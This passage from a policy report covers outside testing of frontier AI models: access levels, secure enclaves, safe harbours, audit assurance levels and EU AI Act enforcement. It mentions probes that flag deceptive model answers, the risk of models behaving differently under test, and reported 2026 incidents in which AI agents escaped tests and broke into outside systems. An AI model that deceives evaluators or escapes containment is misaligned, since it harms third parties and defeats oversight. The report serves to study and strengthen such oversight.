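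Probes can provide such evidence. A probe is a simple statistical tool trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal signals. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that error rate would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 answers might correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right. A probe like this would help researchers decide which answers to examine, but it couldn't establish whether a model was honest.

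The experimenters also had access that outside testers normally lack. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Information and time

Access to a model is of limited use to a researcher who knows little about it. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information about the model separately from access. This information includes the training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal test results and its safeguards. For example, if a model fails a set of virology questions, a tester who knows that the company removed virology papers from the training data can better guess whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to use it.

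Companies can share their own test results with outside evaluators in more or less detail. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. With fuller access, an evaluator could read the company's internal reports and the transcripts behind them, and might find that the company had tested the model badly. But the transcripts could also contain dangerous biological information or reveal weaknesses in the safeguards, so a company might show them only in a monitored room.

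Time is often the tightest limit on outside testing. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week each, whereas the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. In three weeks or less, evaluators can try known attacks and public tests, but they usually can't build new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. The risk of a longer period is that the company may change the model during testing and release something different from what the evaluators saw.

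More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. A team that can see next-word probabilities doesn't have to repeat each question as many times, so it can do more in a week. But a team limited to prompts would struggle to find a well-hidden trigger, even with full access to the company's documents.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into standard packages. Access Level 1 means black-box access, basic information and at least 20 working days. Level 2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the company's tests, and Level 3 adds white-box access, comprehensive information and more time. They call Level 2 "clearly within reach" because they think it is unlikely to create serious security risks, and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Companies have previously offered parts of it, such as fine-tuning and next-word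 probabilities.

An academic could save weeks of negotiation by asking for "Level 2" access instead of drafting a list of permissions. Shared names for access levels would also make agreements easier to compare, but they wouldn't oblige a company to offer any access.

### Why testers need privacy too

Most proposals for structured access protect the model owner's secrets from the evaluator. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the evaluator's secrets matter as much. They formally define a privacy problem as an overlap between what one side needs to learn and what the other wants to hide. If there is an overlap in both directions, the problem is mutual.

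In AI testing, each side usually wants information that the other wants to keep secret. The evaluator wants details of the model's design and training, which are commercial secrets. The company wants to check that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to do that is to watch the tests, which reveals the questions.

When a company runs the interface, it can record every question. It may promise not to, but Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluator has no good way to check. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

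Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger that an AI company could make its model behave differently during a test to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cut pollution only during those tests. An AI company would have little need for such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

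Keeping a test secret from the company that developed the model may make the test less effective, because the company's staff may know how to get more out of the model. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. But evaluators could explain their methods to the company and still keep their questions private.

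The simplest solution is a trusted intermediary that sees both the company's and the researchers' secrets and tells each side only what it needs to know. A government institute could do this, but the company would have to give up some control and the researchers would have to trust the institute with their test.

A company can also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. But Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. Even a thousandfold slowdown would make a one-hour test take about six weeks.

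### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even from the company that operates the machine. It lets two organisations run a computation together without showing each other what they put in. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how to use one for an AI test. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them rents the machine. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
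2. Each side can provide a mock version of its secret material, such as fake questions in the right format, so that the other can write code that will work with the real thing.
3. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It also calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs it using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
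4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If anybody had changed a line of the software, the fingerprint would be different. This check is known as attestation.
5. The company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both over encrypted connections. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
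6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed people and shuts down, which destroys the key.

The code review is hard because the code may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out its sensitive lines. Software then checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn how the company's code works, but can be fairly sure that the code won't copy the questions.

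The agreed result can also give secrets away. A one-megabyte results file could hold a description of the model's design or all the evaluator's questions, though it couldn't hold a hundred-thousandth of a model with 744 billion parameters, which takes up about 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. And if the two sides agree to release the model's full answers to a biology test, the enclave will release any dangerous ones too. The design in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore includes a separate control on what leaves the enclave.

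### What the enclave pilots showed

OpenMined, the nonprofit that has since signed a research agreement with CAISI, ran a small pilot in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used harmless stand-ins for the secrets. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's private questions. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud and used an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI.

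The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, checking and approving the computation. The researcher could see the model's whole design, which no company would accept for a secret model. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

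Google DeepMind announced the first pilots with real secrets on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists its partners as OpenMined, Singapore's AI safety institute, the AI testing group MLCommons and AVERI, which researches AI auditing. The pilots tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

AVERI used MLCommons questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm. AVERI staff decrypted and marked the model's answers. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

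The pilots fell short of the design in several ways. Google's engineers couldn't rewrite all the company's secret code using functions that AVERI could inspect, so AVERI accepted some of it on trust. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the enclave's software to confirm its fingerprint. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google's part in the checking matters because an enclave still requires trust. It protects the evaluator unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude. Here Google was the cloud operator, but it also owned the model and had the most to gain from seeing the questions. The 2024 pilot avoided this conflict of interest, since Microsoft owned neither the model nor the test. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that users must rely on the cloud operator to protect the hardware from physical attack. There is no sign that Google cheated, but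 an independent cloud operator would make the result more convincing to somebody who didn't trust Google.

Trask and colleagues don't report scores, staff hours or costs for the 2026 pilots. They put the slowdown at less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chips. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. The pilots used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was already on sale, so they didn't show that a company would put an unreleased model in an enclave.

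In a different experiment, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested whether researchers could inspect a large model's internals inside an enclave. Tlaie, who has continued this work at Pour Demain, had already argued with Farrell in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that evaluators need to look inside models. The experiment ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. It used vllm-lens, free software from AISI that copies a model's internal signals as it runs.

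*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made this work 33% to 38% slower. Most of the extra delay came from the inspection tool turning off a shortcut. AI chips normally save time by recording a series of instructions and replaying it, but the tool can't copy anything during a replay. Without the shortcut, the processor has to send many more instructions to the chips, and the enclave encrypts each one.

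In one set of timings, a normal run without an enclave took 0.445 seconds. Turning on the inspection tool raised this to 1.567 seconds, and adding the enclave raised it to 2.168. With both, a run took almost five times as long as normal, and the enclave accounted for about a third of the added time. A university could probably tolerate this delay for a short experiment. The vllm-lens developers could reduce it by switching off the shortcut only for the parts of the model under study.

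McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote their account for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform, so they had an interest in a favorable result. Also, because GLM-5.1's weights are public, no secrets were at risk. But the experiment weakens Seth and Sankarapu's doubt that enclaves could run models of more than 405 billion parameters without an unacceptable slowdown.

Companies' largest models may need many linked machines, and the pattern of messages between those machines could reveal details of a model's design. Public pilots have so far protected real secrets only in a small model, and the large model they inspected had no secrets. An institute could usefully pay for a pilot that protects real secrets in a large model.

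### Safe harbours and other contract terms

Contracts can solve some problems that enclaves can't. AI companies' terms of use usually forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which many safety researchers need to try. A researcher who reports a flaw may therefore lose their account or be threatened with legal action. A company can reduce this risk by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

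In March 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a legal safe harbour for people who followed normal rules for reporting flaws, such as telling the company before the public. The signatories also wanted protection from account bans, with independent reviewers deciding who qualified so that a company couldn't just choose friendly researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, later supported safe harbours for outside evaluators.

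A safe harbour doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model, and a company can't promise that prosecutors will leave a researcher alone. A safe harbour could also protect careless people, so Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would limit it to those who follow established good practice. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that the company may want to watch the tests as they happen to make sure researchers are following the rules. A sealed record that only an arbitrator could open after a complaint would reassure the company without showing it the test questions.

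An agreement can also specify in advance who may remove material from a report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version.

They also point to company mergers, where a "clean team" studies both firms' secrets and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. An academic who joined a clean team for an AI test might have to stop consulting for rival developers for a year. That is a sacrifice, but it addresses the company's most reasonable objection to academics, which is that they may also work for its rivals.

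The best time to agree on publication is before anyone knows the result. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a company makes a specific claim about its model and an outside team checks it in an enclave. An independent body sets the minimum standard for passing. The team gets a fixed amount of computing, such as one day on an H100, so that it can't keep searching until it finds something embarrassing. It publishes its verdict whether or not the claim holds up, so the company can't hide a failure.

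If the contract delays publication so that the company can fix a flaw, the team could publish a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its finished report when the delay begins. When the report came out, anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had softened it in the meantime.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Readers of a published test also need to know how thoroughly the testers could examine the model. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AALs describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, and they cover the whole company as well as its models.

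| Level | Usual length | What the auditors get | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in systems they didn't sample |
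| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Surprise inspections, hardware checks and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues describe these costs as rough estimates. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels weren't yet feasible, but AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, but they are also among those who know the work best.

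CAISI's whole $10 million allocation would pay for 16 to 33 audits at the lowest level and leave nothing for its other work. An institute with that budget couldn't audit every company in depth, but it could help set standards for private auditors or check a sample of their work.

Academics could take part in an audit without seeing all of it. A lead auditor would coordinate specialists and take responsibility for the conclusions, so a virologist might assess one set of model answers without learning how the company trains its models. The labels would also discourage readers from making too much of a reassuring result. If testers prompt a model for three weeks and find no evidence of a dangerous ability, the model or the company could still be hiding one.

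### A precedent from official statistics

Statistics offices have long let academics study confidential records but not take them away. At Britain's Office for National Statistics, researchers apply for accreditation, take training and get each project approved as being in the public interest. They then analyse the records, with names removed, on the office's own system, and can't download the data.

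When the researchers want to take out a table or graph, trained staff check whether it could identify anyone. A table showing that two people in a village have a rare disease would fail, but the researchers might be able to combine data from several villages and try again. Researchers who disclose personal information unlawfully can go to prison.

An AI safety institute could copy this system by accrediting academics before it has a model for them to test, and by having its checkers look only at whether a result reveals confidential information. They shouldn't block a result because it embarrasses a company, just as statistics staff don't block a table because it embarrasses a minister.

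The comparison also fails because a model, unlike a census record, can act. With its safeguards off, a model can attack other computers, as AISI discovered in July 2026. A secure room for AI research would have to control what the model did as well as what researchers took out of the room.

Checking that results are safe to publish is also harder in AI safety than in statistics. Statisticians study groups, so they lose little by hiding individuals. In AI safety, a single answer from a model may be the whole finding, and if that answer is a recipe for a toxin, combining it with others doesn't make it safe to publish. The checker might have to be a biologist, and two biologists might disagree about the risk.

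Unlike the people in a census, an AI company can refuse access to researchers who might embarrass it. The statistics office can also read a researcher's code without spoiling the study, but an AI company that reads a private test can train its next model to pass it. A secure room alone therefore doesn't keep both the model and the test private.

### A private biology test and an unreleased model

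Suppose a university team has written 200 private questions about fixing failed virology experiments. Expert virologists get 40% of them right. AISI can use an unreleased model through an interface run by its developer, and the team wants to know how many the model would get right. The table compares three ways to find out.

| Arrangement | What the team learns | What AISI learns | What the company learns |
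|---|---|---|---|
| The team gives AISI its questions | Whatever AISI is allowed to tell it, perhaps nothing | The questions, the answers and the score | AISI's findings, and the questions too if it records them |
| The team works in a secure room at AISI | The answers and the score, though it can take out only checked results | Everything the team does there | AISI's findings, and the questions too if it records them |
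| The team and the company use an enclave | The agreed result, such as a total score | The same result, if the agreement includes AISI | The same result, but not the questions |

Suppose the model gets 160 of the 200 questions right, or 80%. Chance could easily move that score by 5 or 6 percentage points, but it couldn't explain a 40-point lead over the experts. Everyone who sees the score has reason to worry, but their options for responding differ.

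If the team gives AISI its questions, AISI's biologists can read the answers and judge whether the model understood the experiments. The team needs no vetting, but it may never hear the result, and it has to trust both AISI and the company with a test that took months to write. This suits a team that cares more about helping the government than about publishing.

In the secure room, the team's own experts can ask follow-up questions and notice when an answer is right for the wrong reasons. The team would probably learn the most this way, but its experts would need the right vetting, the company's consent and a place on AISI's list for that test. The company might still record what they typed.

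The enclave protects the questions best but gives people the least information. If the team receives only a total score, it can't tell whether a badly worded question misled the marking software. It could ask for the full answers, but they might include a working method for growing a dangerous virus. The company would also have to put its model in the enclave itself, because AISI can't do that with a model it reaches only through an interface. If the score were alarming, AISI would have to judge it without having read the test.

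The team could use the enclave first and agree in advance what to do after a high score. For example, if the model beat the experts by more than 20 points, two vetted members of the team could take 20 of the questions to AISI's secure room and go through the answers with its biologists. The company might then see those 20 questions, but the other 180 would still be private when its next model arrived.

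## Access by legal right in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to open a general-purpose AI model for examination, and to fine the company if it refuses. AISI and CAISI have to ask companies for this access. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office. Outside researchers have no such right, and take part only if the Commission appoints them or a company brings them in to help it comply with the law.

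### What the AI Act provides

The Act's toughest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. The Commission can add other models based on criteria such as their number of users.

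Article 68 sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on these models and how to test them. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from a company, and the panel can ask the Commission to do so.

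Under Article 92, the Commission can examine the model itself when a company's documents don't show whether the company is obeying the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It may appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to do the work. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

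The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission can ask for anything from an API to the source code, the weights and the machines that run the model, including whatever access the company's own employees have. This goes further than the white-box access Charnock and colleagues described, which leaves the weights with the company.

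The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests, while AISI can only request this. The Commission would still have to check that the company had complied, but a company that lied about it would be breaking the law.

In return, Article 78 requires everyone who helps to apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, national security and the investigation. The authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete the data when they no longer need it.

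### Who sits on the panel

The Commission took applications from June to September 2025. It appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), two months before the enforcement powers began. Most are academics. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from each country. That leaves room for 12 people from elsewhere, and the European Commission lists 11. They include Yoshua Bengio, who advises AISI's Alignment Project, and Miles Brundage, lead author of the proposal for AI Assurance Levels.

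These rules depend on nationality, not residence, so they favour different people than the British vetting rules do. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish and works in England. According to the University of Cambridge, three of its academics are on the panel, along with two former members of the same research centre. The Brazilian researcher in London wouldn't need two years' residence to join, but she would compete for one of the 12 places.

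Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They declare their own interests and any relevant interests of their close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. AISI has been less open about its advisers' conflicts of interest.

The rule covers the member's own contracts, so it is unclear how it applies to people whose employers test models for companies. Marius Hobbhahn, a German member, co-founded Apollo Research, one of the groups that test Google DeepMind's models. For an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission also considers shared ownership, management, staff and funding, as well as contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. These checks are sensible, but they may count against the people with the most experience of testing frontier models, who could rarely have gained it without an agreement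 with a company.

The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requests, and it covers travel. It doesn't pay them for work they start themselves, so a member who prepares an alert that the office didn't request will probably do it unpaid.

### From a concern to a request for access

Suppose a panel member in Vienna, a professor of computer security, gets a chatbot sold in Europe to plan a convincing attack on a hospital's network. She thinks the company behind it has underestimated the danger.

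1. She gathers her evidence. An alert must give the company's contact details, the facts and the reasons for concern.
2. She may want the company's own test results. Only a rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a task, can ask for company documents, and at least 20 of the 60 members must authorise the request. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
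3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has received everything.
5. If the office decides to act, it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It would probably start by asking the company for documents. If those didn't settle the matter, the Commission could order the company to give access to the model, naming the tools, the conditions and the deadline.
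6. The Commission appoints evaluators. It can choose the professor without a new selection process because she is already on the panel. The company may object with reasons, and the Commission can end her appointment if the objection clearly shows that she doesn't meet the criteria.

The second step could cause her the most trouble. Any member may start an alert, but only a rapporteur may request documents. If she isn't appointed rapporteur, she has to convince 30 colleagues with what she can learn from the public product. Even if she gets the documents, only she and the others assigned to the task, normally two people, may read them. At least 28 of the 31 members voting for the alert would have to rely on the readers' judgement.

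The restriction makes leaks less likely, which matters because an alert can have serious consequences for a company. But it also makes it harder for experts to check each other's reasoning, which is the purpose of a panel. The professor also has a public option. If she and two colleagues request a hearing, the chair may arrange one with outside witnesses, and the Commission must publish its conclusions.

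The AI Office's two decisions could take four weeks, plus time for the vote and the company's replies. AISI can finish its first automated tests sooner, but only if the company agrees to testing.

A majority of the panel can require the AI Office to respond, but not to carry out an evaluation. That is still more formal influence than academics have at AISI or CAISI, where no rule requires officials to respond to an outside scientist's warning within a fixed time.

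### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Companies will probably arrange more of Europe's outside testing than the Commission will. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

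Under the Code, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions. The company can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

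Evaluators must get enough access, information, time and computing power for the test they are running. That can include a helpful-only version of the model and, where appropriate, the model's internal signals. "Where appropriate" gives the company considerable room to dispute whether it must share those signals.

The Code's rules for the period after release may help academics more. A company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may not train on their questions without permission.

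The company also promises not to sue these evaluators or cut off their access because of their tests or what they publish. The evaluators must follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws and act in good faith, which means they can't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The reporting procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 working days unless an exceptional reason, such as a material increase in the risk, makes a longer delay necessary. Neither AISI nor CAISI has published a comparable limit on how long a company can delay a paper.

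This is a safe harbour in a government-backed code, but it protects evaluators to whom the company has given access. A student who breaks a chatbot's safeguards from an ordinary account probably can't rely on it. The company also chooses these evaluators, the weakness hundreds of researchers warned about in their 2024 open letter.

The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026. Evaluators should be free from managerial, financial or operational influence by the company whose model they evaluate. Financial independence is hard to define when that company pays for the evaluation, and participants suggested changes to how the office would score it.

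The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside companies. The workshop will cover what these evaluators should be able to see and publish, and when a company may delay or redact a report. The office also asks how to judge an evaluator's past work when a confidentiality agreement covers it. Under such agreements, an academic could do excellent tests for three companies and be unable to show the office any proof of them.

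### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission has started by requesting documents. It first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a spokesman said the Commission could also evaluate models and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

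Two incidents that summer gave the Commission its first difficult case. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

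The scientific panel discussed the incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. This is the clearest example so far of the panel influencing an investigation. When the panel met on 23 November, its members were still working out the scope of their first projects.

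The Commission had not announced a qualified alert or an evaluation under Article 92 by the end of November. An evaluation may come later, since insufficient documents are a reason to hold one under the Act. An alert may also have gone unannounced, because the panel's rules don't list alerts among the things the Commission must publish.

It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that it doesn't apply here because Hugging Face's computers were real. The companies could reply that they never meant to test on those computers.

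If the lawyers are right, the EU's power is strongest over models already on sale, while AISI's voluntary agreements cover unreleased models. The Code narrows this gap because it calls for signatories to test models before release, but the company chooses the evaluators for those tests.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The Commission has the power to check them, but it has yet to show that it has enough staff and equipment to do so regularly.

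### What the experts may publish

The professor in Vienna can publish what she learned from the public chatbot before she joined the investigation, but not confidential information from the company's documents or from examining its model for the Commission. Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the EU treaty's duty of professional secrecy continues after they leave.

| Role | Who chooses the researcher | What the researcher may see | Who controls publication |
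|---|---|---|---|
| Panel rapporteur | The Commission | Company documents, for a limited time | The Commission |
| Expert evaluating a model under Article 92 | The Commission | Up to everything the company's staff can see | The Commission |
| Evaluator before release under the Code | The company | What the test needs | Depends on the contract |
| Evaluator after release under the Code | The company, using published criteria | The most capable version on sale and the one with the fewest safeguards | The evaluator, usually after 30 working days at most |

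The Commission has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last ground is broad enough that officials could use it to withhold an opinion that embarrassed a European AI company, although nothing suggests that they have.

A company has less control over disclosure here than it may have under a private contract. In a case that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require the company to mark what it considers secret, justify each claim and describe each passage it removes. If the company doesn't, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets. The Commission can also publish information over the company's objection if there is an overriding interest in disclosure and it gives at least a week's notice. These rules would also suit a voluntary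 testing agreement, although they give the power to publish to the Commission rather than to the scientist who found the problem.

Article 78 makes an exception for cases such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public. An expert who found that a company had hidden a serious danger might be able to rely on this exception, but she would have to interpret the law herself and risk a lawsuit.

The duty to delete data also hinders ordinary science. If a critic challenges the Commission's findings two years later, the professor may no longer have the transcripts she would need to answer. The panel's rules forbid members to delegate their responsibilities, so she cannot give part of her work to a doctoral student. If a student later chose the same weakness as a thesis topic, the professor would face the same dilemma as one who divides the week between a university and AISI.
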